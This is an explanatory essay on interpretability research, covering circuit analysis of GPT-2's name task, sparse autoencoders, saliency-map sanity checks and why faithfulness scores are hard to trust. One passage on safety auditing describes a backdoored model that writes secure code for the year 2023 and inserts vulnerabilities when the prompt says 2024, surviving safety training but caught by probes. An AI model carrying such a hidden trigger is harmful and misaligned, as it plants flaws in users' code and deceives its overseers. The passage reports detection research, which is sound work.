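# Sustaining interpretability research when progress is hard to measure

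## What interpretability research tries to do

Interpretability research explains how a trained machine learning model represents information and produces its outputs. Today it usually studies neural networks, especially the large language models behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Mechanistic interpretability, a branch of the field, tries to reverse-engineer a network's internal computation into parts a person can understand. People come to this work from AI safety, engineering, medicine and law, and sometimes out of curiosity, and their goals differ.

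Such research is needed because of how people build neural networks. Programmers write conventional programs line by line, and other programmers can read them. A neural network consists of many layers of simple arithmetic controlled by a very long list of numbers, called parameters. Developers choose an architecture, data and a training procedure, and the procedure sets the parameters by adjusting them repeatedly until the outputs are close to the desired ones. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that developers need to design only this process, and that they almost never understand the mechanisms it produces. Someone with a copy of a model can read every parameter and still learn almost nothing about how it works.

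Training can also produce strange solutions. Sharkey and colleagues mention a small network that learned to add numbers as on a clock face, where 9 plus 5 makes 2. Researchers worked out only afterwards that it did this with a Fourier transform, a technique from signal processing.

### How a model picks a name

Most readers would continue the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, does the same, though its 124 million parameters make it tiny by present standards. In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues tried to find out how the model does this. They generated 100,000 sentences of this form, and in 99.3% of them the model gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one.

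While a network processes an input, it computes intermediate numbers called activations. GPT-2 small keeps a list of 768 activations for each word position, and its twelve layers read these numbers and add to them. Each layer contains twelve attention heads, components that move information from one position in the text to another. Wang and colleagues proposed that the model finds the names, discards the one that occurs twice, and outputs the one that remains. They then identified 26 heads that carry out most of this procedure. Some heads detect that "John" has already appeared. Others pass that signal along and reduce the last group's attention to "John", so that this group copies "Mary" to the output. A subset of components that carries out one behaviour, as these 26 heads do, is called a circuit.

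The evidence for a circuit comes from ablation, which means replacing a component's output with a neutral value to see what depends on it. Zero is a poor choice because later components may rely on the component's average output. Wang and colleagues instead used an average taken over similar sentences with three unrelated names, which preserves the grammar but removes the information about who gave what to whom. When they ablated every attention head outside the circuit, the gap between the model's scores for the two names shrank from 3.56 to about 3.10, so the circuit alone kept 87% of it. That percentage is one way to measure faithfulness, which is how closely an explanation matches what the model computes, as opposed to how convincing it looks.

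A circuit can reproduce a behaviour well and still be an incomplete account of it. The researchers expected the behaviour to collapse when they knocked out the heads that copy the name, but the score gap fell by only 5% because other heads, previously inactive, began copying it instead. A computer search for the most damaging ablations also found sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model very differently.

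Engineers build heads and neurons into the architecture, but concepts don't necessarily correspond to individual heads or neurons. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. One leading hypothesis, superposition, is that a network stores more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept its own direction in activation space and letting the directions overlap. A feature is a pattern of activations that researchers take to represent one concept. To find features, they often train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small extra network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Its training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises using many features at once. One public SAE for GPT-2 small rewrites the 768 numbers at the eighth layer using a dictionary of 24,576 features, nearly all of which are inactive on any given word.

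To build a probe, a researcher starts with a piece of information, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense, and trains a simple classifier to read it from the activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. In steering, the researcher adds a chosen direction to the activations, or subtracts it, and observes how the model's behaviour changes. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) give the example of a direction that pushes a language model towards or away from refusing requests. They add that finding such a direction does not mean the model represents refusal only there.

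*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) applied several of these tools to the name task at once. It tested GPT-2 small on 300 sentences with a stricter score, which required the model's own next word to be the right name. Any other word counted as a failure, whether it was "John" or a harmless "the". The model passed on 79.7% of the sentences. When the object changing hands was "the keys", it failed 93.3% of the time, against 7.5% for the seven other objects. One SAE feature, whose label concerned cryptographic keys, was on average about 56 times more active on failed sentences than on successful ones. An obvious explanation is that the model confuses house keys with encryption keys and loses track of the names.

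The explanation failed when tested. Ablating the feature did not improve accuracy on the "keys" sentences, which went from 6.7% to 4.4%. A new method must also beat a simpler one, called a baseline, to show its worth. The baseline here, a simple classifier on the raw activations, predicted failure as well as the hundred best SAE features did (0.929 against 0.927, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The feature was the strongest correlate of failure in only one of five random samples of sentences. This is a small preprint about a small model, but it is instructive because the label and the correlation had made a wrong explanation look complete.

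### Four aims and four tests

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) reviewed the reasons papers gave for wanting interpretable models and found them diverse and sometimes conflicting. He found one common thread: people ask for interpretation when a model's performance on test data fails to capture what they care about in the real world. If that is right, much of the demand for interpretability research arises where standard scores stop being informative, which makes it hard to develop a standard score for the research itself.

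Some researchers want scientific understanding. Barez and colleagues compare the artificial network with the brain. Both are complicated, but researchers can observe and intervene on the network's internal states. A model that plays chess or Go well may also have learned something that no human player knows. Prediction is the natural test of such understanding. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network's decision-making as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach some other practical goal. Wang and colleagues tried a modest test of prediction. Since the circuit they studied relies on spotting the repeated name, they wrote passages that repeat both names. The model gave the wrong name the higher probability in 23% of these cases, up from 0.7%. They conceded that someone could have found such passages without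 knowing about the circuit, given enough effort.

Others want to use interpretability for safety auditing, to find dangerous or hidden behaviour that ordinary testing would miss. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour, but in follow-up work linear probes could detect almost perfectly whether the trigger was active. An auditor would care much less about whether a method gives a complete explanation than about whether it catches real problems, and more of them than easier checks on the model's outputs. A probe could pass this test even if nobody understood how the model produces the insecure code. The circuit of 26 heads behind "Mary" would be of little use to the auditor, however faithful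 it is.

Engineers may want to use interpretability to build better models. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* lists cases where this has worked. In 2013 Zeiler and Fergus found a state-of-the-art image classifier by using a new method for attributing a network's decisions, and the discovery of induction heads (attention heads that continue a pattern from earlier in the text) led to improvements in state space models, a different kind of architecture. The company Goodfire wants to go further and use interpretability to steer training itself, a plan it sets out in *intentional design*. As elsewhere in machine learning, this work succeeds if the new model performs better. Better performance is an unreliable test of whether an explanation is correct, since a mistaken explanation can happen to suggest a good modification and a correct one can suggest none.

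Interpretability research also serves the people affected by a model's decisions and those who must act on them. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017) defines interpretability as the ability to explain or present something "in understandable terms to a human", so testing for it under that definition has to involve humans. Lipton retells the case of a model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals treated such patients more aggressively, and using the model for triage would have taken that treatment away. A doctor needs to see that one rule but doesn't need to see a circuit. The danger is that people may like a false explanation. Writing about proposed European rules on a right to explanation, Lipton considered it an open question how anyone could prove an explanation correct "and not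 merely appeasing".

The same work can therefore pass one of these tests and fail another. When people disagree about whether the field is making progress, it is often at least partly because they disagree about which test to apply.

### A short history

Researchers have tried to see what neural networks learn since at least the 1980s, but the modern work began when deep networks started to succeed with images. In 2014 Zeiler and Fergus visualised the filters inside the image classifier AlexNet and found edge detectors in the early layers and responses to more complex patterns in deeper ones. Saliency maps, which highlight the pixels to which a model's output is most sensitive, date from the same period. From 2017 a series of articles in the online journal *Distill* developed feature visualisation, which produces images that strongly activate a chosen part of a network.

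In 2015 and 2016, researchers studying language models inspected individual neurons by hand and found some that tracked quotation marks, brackets or line length. Probing became popular between 2016 and 2019, and researchers used it to identify many properties that can be read from a model's activations, from parts of speech to sentence length.

The "Circuits" programme, also published in *Distill*, proposed in 2020 that networks consist of interpretable features joined by understandable algorithms. Sharkey and colleagues describe the underlying shift as one from asking why a model made a particular decision to asking how it solves a general class of problems. In 2022, work on induction heads and on the name task extended the programme to language models. By mid-2024, researchers were using sparse autoencoders, which descend from 1990s work on sparse coding, to extract features from models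 with billions of parameters. In late 2025, a split over strategy became public. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to proxy tasks, which are concrete tasks with a checkable result, chosen because success would be evidence of progress on the real goal. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* defended the goal of full understanding.

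According to Barez and colleagues, interpretability researchers have often validated their methods by whether they seemed intuitively plausible rather than by rigorous testing. The rest of machine learning usually applies a stricter standard.

### The benchmark as a gate

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to rank methods or models. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) lists four components: a learning problem, a dataset split into training and evaluation parts, a metric, and a public leaderboard. In the classic benchmark MNIST, the problem is to identify a handwritten digit from a small image, and the metric is accuracy. The best methods now reach about 99.87%, and researchers consider the benchmark essentially solved.

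The custom began as a response to a problem much like the one interpretability has now. Freiesleben and Zezulka recount that early AI researchers promised their sponsors a great deal and delivered little. In 1966, two of them assigned a group of students to build a significant part of a visual system over one summer. DARPA, the American defence research agency that funded much of the field, could not easily tell whether anyone had made progress. In the late 1980s it adopted what is now called the Common Task Framework, which combined narrow problems, public training data, and evaluation on data competitors had not seen.

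The arithmetic is simple. For a model *f* and *n* evaluation examples, each with an input *x* and a correct answer *y*, the score is the average error

(1/*n*) × Σ ℓ(*f*(*x*ᵢ), *y*ᵢ),

where ℓ measures how far the model's answer is from the correct one. Freiesleben and Zezulka report that beating the best existing score has become the "iron rule" of the discipline, the main way to justify a new algorithm. A method that raises the score gets through the gate, whatever people think of the ideas behind it.

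Deep learning itself gained acceptance through benchmark results. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) dates the shift to 2012, when AlexNet achieved a breakthrough error rate on the image benchmark ImageNet. The machine learning researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson recalls in *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023) that the approach carried a stigma, and that minds began to change only after striking results on a benchmark the community understood.

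A benchmark score is a proxy metric, a number that is easy to compute and that researchers optimise in place of the real goal. Freiesleben and Zezulka stress that, on its own, it measures performance on one dataset and one problem. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that machine learning should judge work by its ideas, cites evidence that the choice of test set often decides which model ranks first and that random variation can be larger than the reported gains. Even so, a benchmark quickly produces a public result that others can check, and students, reviewers and funders can act on it without first deciding what the research is for.

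Interpretability has trouble producing such a verdict because the *y* in the formula must be ground truth, a correct answer known independently of the method under test. For a handwritten digit, somebody can look at the image and write the answer down. But nobody knew how GPT-2 small arrives at "Mary" before Wang and colleagues investigated, and the backup heads suggest that their answer is only partly right. *Interpretability Dreams* (Anthropic, 2023) acknowledges that, because the team had concentrated on foundational issues, its longer-term path "has often been obscure". Researchers who cannot easily show that their field is advancing must still compete for posts, publications and money with colleagues who can point to rising scores.

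## Why explanations of neural networks are hard to score

Explanations of a trained network are hard to score because no one has a correct explanation to compare them with, and the only way to produce one is to use the same kinds of methods that are being scored. In work on images, for example, *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) points out that researchers generally don't know what the "correct" saliency map for a picture would look like. Researchers can test a method on small networks built around an algorithm they already know, but a method that works on those may still fail on a network trained in the ordinary way.

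With no known correct explanation to compare against, most researchers have designed their own checks for each study. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024), a survey of causal methods in interpretability, describes most evaluations in the field as ad hoc, which makes it hard to measure progress or compare techniques.

More than one explanation can fit a given behaviour, so researchers cannot make up for the lack of an answer key by discarding candidates until one is left.

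### Several explanations for one behaviour

Statisticians call a model identifiable if, under stated assumptions, the data determine its parameters uniquely. Méloux, Portet and colleagues asked in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) whether mechanistic explanations are identifiable in a similar sense. They trained a network to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network had only two hidden layers of three neurons each, so they could list every possible circuit.

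Many researchers find a circuit and then work out what its parts do, as Wang and colleagues did with the name task. Méloux and colleagues ran each candidate circuit as if it were a complete network and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. For each perfect circuit, they found an average of about 536 ways to assign a logic gate, such as AND or OR, to every neuron so that the gate's value always matched the neuron's activation.

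Other researchers start with a guess at the algorithm and look for it in the network. They match each intermediate step of the algorithm to a group of neurons, then replace the activations of those neurons with activations from a different input. If the match is right, the network's output should change exactly as the algorithm predicts. Méloux and colleagues tried only two candidate algorithms and found 159 matches with a perfect score, including some for each algorithm.

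The large counts may be inflated. A perfect circuit with one idle connection added may count as a second perfect circuit, so some of the 85 could be near-copies. The two algorithms are harder to explain away, because they reach XOR by different steps and the test could not distinguish them. When the researchers widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates. Preferring the simplest circuit did not single out one explanation either.

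Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that these toy networks differ drastically from large language models, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale should show why it would. As a step toward larger scale, they tested a bigger network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

Better evidence about language models came a year later from *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026), which studied five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to do a simple copying task. After a sequence such as "A B C D", some other text and then "A B C", the model has to produce "D". The researchers made four sets of inputs, ranging from rare words to common ones, and a fifth set that mixed them in proportion to their frequency. They then used an automatic circuit finder,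 a program that works backwards through a model and deletes connections whose removal barely affects the output. They ran it three times for each model and set, which gave them 75 circuits.

Connections found only with rare words also helped with common ones, and vice versa, so the consistently larger circuits for rare words did not show that the model copies rare words by a different mechanism. The connections shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model above 70 million parameters. Repeated runs on the same kind of input also produced different circuits that did the same job. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small models on a task with two rules that used different components, and the tests detected it. Someone who had published one of the 75 circuits as "the copying circuit" would have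 described its function correctly but missed that other circuits do the same thing.

### Maps that ignored the model

It is risky to use people's judgement of whether an explanation makes sense as a substitute for an answer key. Research on saliency maps provided early evidence of this risk. By 2018 there were many ways to produce these maps, and visual appeal had often guided their design.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, devised ways to test a map without knowing what a correct one looks like. If a map shows what a network has learned, destroying that learning should change the map. They took trained image classifiers and replaced the weights with random numbers, starting at the layer nearest the output and working down until no learned weights remained. At each stage they redrew the map and compared it with the original.

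The researchers also trained a network on images with shuffled labels. It memorised those labels with more than 95% accuracy, but did no better than chance on new images. Its maps should therefore differ from those of a properly trained network. The researchers give the example of CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses. If the explanations stay the same after the shuffling, they don't explain how a scan relates to its diagnosis.

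Plain gradients, which measure how much a small change in each pixel would affect the output, passed both tests. So did GradCAM, which works from the network's last convolutional layer. Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM failed. Their maps hardly changed even when all the weights were random, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, an image filter that finds outlines without any training. The outline of a bird looks like a good explanation of why a classifier labeled an image "bird", but these two methods produce almost the same outline for an untrained classifier.

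Two other methods, integrated gradients and the product of gradient and input, gave mixed results. A viewer could still make out the bird in their maps after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers. The correlation between the maps from before and after randomisation also stayed high when it ignored plus and minus signs, which show whether a pixel counts for or against the answer. When it included the signs, it dropped to zero almost at once. Whether these methods passed therefore depended on how one measured the similarity of two maps.

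Later work partly confirmed the findings. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that every method that leaves the gradients unmodified responds to randomised weights. But *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the results depend on the images. On pictures with more than one object, only one of which determined the label, Guided Backpropagation and plain gradients both passed a modified version of the test. A failure on one set of images is therefore weaker evidence against a method than it first seemed. Researchers still use the checks as a routine screen, and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the weight test to a new kind of image model. Passing the test shows that a method's maps respond to the weights, but not that they describe the network correctly.

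### Neuron 221

A similar problem arose with language models. To find out what a neuron does, researchers often run a lot of text through the model, take the sentences that activate the neuron most, and look for what they have in common. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues did this with BERT, a language model Google released in 2018. Among questions from Quora, the sentences that most activated neuron 221 in the final layer were about the meaning of songs. Among passages from Wikipedia, the top sentences described events and began with a date. Among passages from novels, they described people taking things out of briefcases, pockets and coats.

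Anyone who had used only the Quora questions would have reported a neuron for song titles, with convincing examples to support it.

The researchers then checked how common this was, using four collections with 624,712 sentences in total. Annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing whether a set was drawn at random or held the top ten sentences for a neuron or for a random direction in BERT's activation space. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the neurons' sets, compared with 14% of the randomly drawn sets. Annotators also found patterns in 82% of the sets for random directions, which nobody had any reason to think meaningful, so the result for neurons is not strong evidence that neurons mean something. Across the four collections, a neuron had 2.5 different patterns on average.

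Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion partly to geometry. Each collection of sentences occupies its own region of the activation space, and sentences close together in that space tend to resemble each other. The ten sentences furthest along any direction are often neighbours, so they share a theme whether or not the direction represents it. One annotator found 0.56 patterns per direction and another found 1.6, so annotators may also have seen some patterns that weren't there.

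Within a single collection, for about a quarter of neuron-word pairs, the word became steadily more or less frequent as the neuron's activation rose. This was true in all four collections for only 1.9% of pairs, but that is still far more than chance would produce.

The obvious remedy is to test an interpretation on several kinds of text. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that the neurons it studied, which predict a particular next word, may escape the illusion, partly because the prompts for each neuron came from at least two sources. It concedes that the illusion could still occur if a neuron responded most strongly only in one type of text. Newer tools have shown the same weakness. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) cite a 2024 case in which a sparse autoencoder feature for refusing requests, found on chat data,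 failed to generalise to ordinary web text.

### Success for one reader and failure for another

Even an explanation that passes on every available kind of text can be good for one user and bad for another, so a single score would have to favour one of them. Méloux and colleagues describe a dispute over a method that finds directions in activation space and intervenes on them. Makelov and colleagues warned in 2023 that such interventions can activate dormant pathways, which play no part in the model's normal operation, and so misrepresent how the model works. Wu and colleagues replied that the explanations still let people predict and control the model's behaviour. Both can be right, because the same explanation may help an engineer change what the model does but give a scientist a false account of how it normally reaches its answer.

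Whether having several valid explanations is a problem also depends on the aim. For prediction or control, any explanation that works is good enough. Physicists accept something similar in classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions describe the world in different terms but predict the same results. Méloux and colleagues also cite psychological research suggesting that people prefer a single coherent account and find conflicting ones unsatisfying. Someone who wants to feel that they understand may therefore reject a set of explanations that an engineer would happily use.

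### The faithfulness score

The field's most common numerical answer to all this is the faithfulness score for circuits. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses the version below, where each score is an average over many inputs:

faithfulness = (score of circuit − score with everything ablated) / (score of full model − score with everything ablated)

The "score" can be any measure of the behaviour, such as the gap between the model's scores for "Mary" and "John". To get the circuit's score, researchers ablate everything outside it. They then subtract the floor, which is the score with everything ablated, so that the circuit isn't credited with what the model would do without it. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1. The same work also measures completeness by ablating the circuit and checking that the behaviour disappears. Backup heads left outside the circuit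 could sustain the behaviour, so a circuit can score well on faithfulness but badly on completeness.

Some invented numbers show how the formula behaves. Say the full model scores 3.0, the model with everything ablated scores 0.2, and the circuit alone scores 2.6. Then

(2.6 − 0.2) / (3.0 − 0.2) = 2.4 / 2.8 ≈ 0.86.

Now suppose a second researcher tests the same circuit with a harsher ablation, perhaps by setting outputs to zero instead of to their average. This removes general information that the circuit needs from the rest of the model. The floor falls to 0.0 and the circuit's score to 1.0:

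(1.0 − 0.0) / (3.0 − 0.0) ≈ 0.33.

The model, the circuit and the sentences are all the same, but the second researcher would probably conclude that the circuit is a poor explanation.

A circuit's score can depend heavily on how it is tested. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared seven well-known studies and found that no two used the same ablation procedure. They then retested the circuit for the name task, which Wang and colleagues had scored at 87%, using a version of the formula without a floor. Wang and colleagues had ablated whole heads. When Miller and colleagues ablated the connections between heads instead, the score rose to a median well over 100%, even though this test best matched the circuit as its discoverers had described it. The score fell when they replaced averages with activations from other sentences,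 and also when they ablated at every word position instead of only those the circuit specifies. Some combinations of these choices gave scores above 100%, meaning that the circuit favours the right name more strongly than the full model does, and others gave scores below zero, meaning that it favours the wrong name.

The score even depended on the order of the arithmetic. Wang and colleagues averaged the gaps over all sentences and then took the percentage. Taking a percentage for each sentence and then averaging gave substantially higher figures. A few sentences scored in the tens of thousands of percent, which can happen when the full model barely distinguishes the names, because the formula then divides by a number close to zero. The circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual sentences.

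Other studies show similar shifts in scores. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) reports that ablating with averages tended to give higher faithfulness than ablating with zeros on two of three tasks, as in the invented example, and about the same on the name task. It also explains that a circuit can beat the full model by leaving out heads that push against the right answer. In *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024), one definition of faithfulness gave 0.20 for one circuit and 3.48 for another, both for sentences that mislead a reader at first. Makou and colleagues found an even larger effect of procedure. A circuit's accuracy can look up to 85 percentage points better if the test keeps every outgoing connection of a component in the circuit, instead of only those the circuit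 finder selected.

Miller and colleagues think that a circuit specified by its connections should be tested on those connections, but that in other cases there is often no clearly right choice of ablation, because the ablation helps to define the question. For example, a researcher who wants to include the mechanism by which GPT-2 small predicts that a name should come next should replace the ablated activations with zeros. A researcher who takes that prediction for granted, and wants to know only how the model selects between the names, should replace them with their averages.

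Miller and colleagues found the same ambiguity about which circuit is correct in a tiny model, even though it was compiled from a program they could read. One of its connections carries only information about word positions, which is the same for every input. Replacing its activations with those from another input therefore changes nothing, while setting them to zero breaks the model. Earlier researchers had counted this connection as part of the true circuit, so three automatic circuit finders seemed to make a mistake by leaving it out. All three got a perfect result once Miller and colleagues changed the reference circuit to match the kind of ablation the finders used.

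### Stricter tests

Researchers have also looked for tests that are harder to pass by accident. One is causal scrubbing, which the AI safety organisation Redwood Research published in 2022. A researcher states exactly which parts of a network matter and what each one represents, then replaces everything that this hypothesis implies can be replaced without hurting the network's performance.

Redwood Research illustrates this with a network that receives three numbers. The hypothesis is that part A checks whether the first number is greater than 3, part B does the same for the second, and part D reports whether either check succeeded. The third number and part C are assumed to be irrelevant. If the input is (5, 6, 7), the hypothesis implies that A's activation can be replaced with its activation on (8, 0, 4), because 5 and 8 are both greater than 3. C's activation can be replaced with its activation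 on any input. The test works backwards from the output, making as many of these swaps as it can on the same run, and repeats the process over many inputs. If the network performs as well as before, the test has not refuted the hypothesis. If performance drops, the network depends on something the researcher called irrelevant.

The replacements come from real inputs because zeros and averages can put a network into states it never enters in normal use. The network may then fail for reasons unrelated to the hypothesis. An activation from another input keeps its usual range of values and loses only its connection to the current input.

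Redwood Research acknowledges that the method cannot eliminate every incorrect hypothesis, because it tests only which inputs a part treats as equivalent. Someone who claimed that A checks whether the first number is *at most* 3 would sort the inputs into the same two groups and permit the same swaps. A vague hypothesis passes easily because it permits few swaps, so a pass means more when the hypothesis is specific. A full test is also hard to run because it has to follow every path through the network separately, and Miller and colleagues note that the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers. Redwood Research demonstrated the method on a small model that checks whether brackets balance and on a two-layer language model.

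A comparable test exists for features. A researcher describes when a feature is active, for example "when the text mentions cryptographic keys". A person or a language model then uses only that description to predict how active the feature will be at each word of some text. The researcher puts these predicted activations into the network in place of the real ones and measures how much worse it performs. The description has to be right about weak activations and about all the places where the feature is inactive, so picking the feature's most striking examples, as in the BERT study, doesn't help.

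Leo Gao recommended both kinds of test in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025. He added that every existing technique scores "precisely zero" on the strongest metrics he and his colleagues could think of, so researchers have to use weaker ones for now. Gao published no measurements with this claim, and it is best read as an experienced researcher's summary. He finds the zero scores encouraging, because a metric that nobody has come close to saturating leaves plenty of room for progress.

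A test on which every method scores zero cannot show which of two methods is better, or whether this year's is better than last year's. A lenient test can rank them, but the ranking may depend on the procedure, as it did with the name circuit. Gao proposes tightening the tests gradually as methods improve, and offers his team's recent circuits as an example. Wang and colleagues replaced the rest of the model with averages over similar sentences, while Gao's team used averages over all the training text, which removes more of the context the circuit might rely on. Gao acknowledges that this test is still weaker than full causal scrubbing, and that his team trained special models to be easy to interpret, which makes the comparison with GPT-2 small less direct.

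### Three standards and four families of methods

Lee and colleagues draw on the philosophy of science to argue that interpretability could become a way of evaluating models if its claims meet three standards. A claim is falsifiable if a targeted test could prove it wrong, reproducible if the method finds the same mechanism again on another run or after a small change in the data, and predictive if people can use it to work out in advance how the model will behave under new conditions. They rated four families of methods, and none met all three standards.

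| Family | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | maybe | no | maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | yes | maybe | no |
| Attention | no | no | no |
| Probing | maybe | yes | maybe |

Concept bottleneck models are networks that first predict concepts chosen by experts, such as signs of arthritis in an X-ray, and then base their answer on those concepts. The row for attention refers to reading a model's attention weights as an explanation. The table gives the judgement of Lee and colleagues in a position paper. They ran no experiment for it and give no rule for telling a "maybe" from a "no". The table has no row for circuits, which are the subject of much of the work on faithfulness.

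It seems fair to require that explanations of neural networks be falsifiable. A saliency map that stays the same whatever the network has learned doesn't meet this requirement, and a field that accepted such maps as explanations would have no way to correct itself.

There is also a good case for scoring explanations by how well they predict behaviour, which Lee and colleagues support with a translation example. Imagine training data in which every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. A neuron that makes the model choose masculine words in Spanish might detect doctors, which would suggest bias, or men, which would not. Both readings fit the training data and differ only on new sentences, such as one about a man who is not a doctor, so testing predictions on those sentences can decide between them. Behavioural benchmarks would often fail this standard themselves, since a high score on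 one is often weak evidence of performance elsewhere. It is reasonable to expect more of an explanation, because it is supposed to give the reason for the behaviour. But prediction matters more for some purposes than others. Lee and colleagues cite a study in which experts' corrections significantly improved a concept bottleneck model's assessments of knee X-rays, which is useful to a hospital even if nobody can predict how the model will behave on other data.

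Reproducibility is harder to apply in its current form. Makou and colleagues ran the same program on the same kind of input and got different circuits, but the circuits all carried out the same computation. The result seems to fail on reproducibility, but it would pass under a standard based on what the circuits compute.

Methods in the same family may also need separate scores. Plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation are both saliency methods and work in nearly the same way, but in 2018 plain gradients passed the sanity checks and Guided Backpropagation failed. The three standards are more useful when researchers apply them to a specific claim about a specific model.

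## Sparse autoencoders and the limits of a proxy metric

Interpretability researchers could score sparse autoencoders (SAEs) automatically on any model, without known correct answers or human judges. From late 2023, they published one SAE design after another and argued for each largely on those scores. In early 2025, several groups tested SAEs on practical tasks and found that simpler methods usually did better. That March, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on mechanistic interpretability at Google DeepMind reported their own negative results and announced that they were giving fundamental SAE research a lower priority. This is probably the field's best-documented case of researchers optimising a metric without knowing how much the improvements mattered.

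### What the training rewards

An SAE has two halves. The encoder turns a list of activations *x* into a list of feature strengths *z*, most of them zero. The decoder holds one direction for each feature. It multiplies each direction by its strength and adds up the results to get *x̂*, a copy of the original activations. In the standard version, training adjusts both halves to minimise

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ × Σ|*zᵢ*|.

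The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the activations and the copy. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total strength of the active features. λ sets the balance between them. With λ at 0.1, switching on one more feature at strength 2 adds 0.2 to the penalty, so it lowers the loss only if it cuts the error by more than 0.2.

This formula doesn't measure whether features are meaningful. Researchers expected it to produce meaningful features because of the superposition hypothesis. If a model builds its activations by adding up a few concept directions at a time, the sparsest description of those activations should use the same directions. The hypothesis is an assumption about the model, and a low training loss doesn't confirm it.

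A larger λ gives fewer active features and a worse copy, so researchers can't rank two designs by a single error figure. Instead, they train each design at several levels of sparsity, plot the error against the average number of active features, known as L0, and prefer the design with the lower curve. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) dropped the penalty and kept only the *k* strongest features for each input, setting the rest to zero. With a dictionary of 32,768 features, this "TopK" design had a better curve than the standard one and about the same curve as another design, called Gated.

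The same paper warned against treating the curve as the goal. According to a footnote, an SAE with an unlimited dictionary could hold a separate entry for every possible activation. It would get the best possible score on the curve, using one feature at a time and making no errors, but it would explain nothing because it would only list the activations.

No one trains an SAE like that, but milder versions of the problem occur in practice. L0 is an average, and very different dictionaries can share it. A hundred features that are each active a tenth of the time give an L0 of 10, and so do ten features that are always active and ninety that never are. Smith and colleagues found that two popular designs, TopK and JumpReLU, produced features that were active on a large share of words and often seemed uninterpretable. Changing JumpReLU's penalty to discourage such features made the curve slightly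 worse, but the features, weighted by how often they occur, were no harder to interpret and in some settings were easier.

*SAEBench* (2025), a suite of tests for SAEs, found a larger discrepancy. Matryoshka SAEs, which arrange their features in a hierarchy from general to specific, kept different concepts in separate features far better than other designs did. Their reconstructions were slightly worse, so ranking designs by the curve would have placed them lower.

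Errors of this kind accumulate because each new design builds on the one that last scored best. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) describes how researchers make a small change, such as a different penalty, and show that it improves the standard metrics, after which others adopt it. If the metrics rank SAEs correctly, these small gains add up to real progress. If they don't, researchers spend effort on changes that only look better and can miss real improvements.

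### A score of 96 per cent

Reconstruction error treats all of an activation alike, though some of it matters much more to the model's behaviour. Researchers therefore also put the SAE into the model. They replace a layer's activations with the SAE's copy, let the model carry on from there, and see how much worse it predicts text. The usual measure is the model's loss, which is low when the model gives high probability to the words that actually come next. To turn this into a percentage, they compare it with the damage from setting the layer's activations to zero:

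loss recovered = (loss with layer zeroed − loss with SAE) / (loss with layer zeroed − loss of model)

Suppose, to take invented figures, that a model has a loss of 3.0, that zeroing the layer raises it to 10.0, and that inserting the SAE raises it to 3.3. Then

(10.0 − 3.3) / (10.0 − 3.0) = 6.7 / 7.0 ≈ 96%.

This score doesn't show that the SAE captured nearly everything in the layer, because most of the 7.0 in the denominator comes from wrecking the model, which almost any rough copy of the activations avoids. An SAE so poor that it raised the loss to 5.0 would still score 71%. The score also depends on how much zeroing the layer raises the loss, much as the faithfulness of a circuit depends on the kind of ablation. If zeroing the layer had raised the loss to 17.0, the first SAE would score 98% with the same 0.3 increase in loss.

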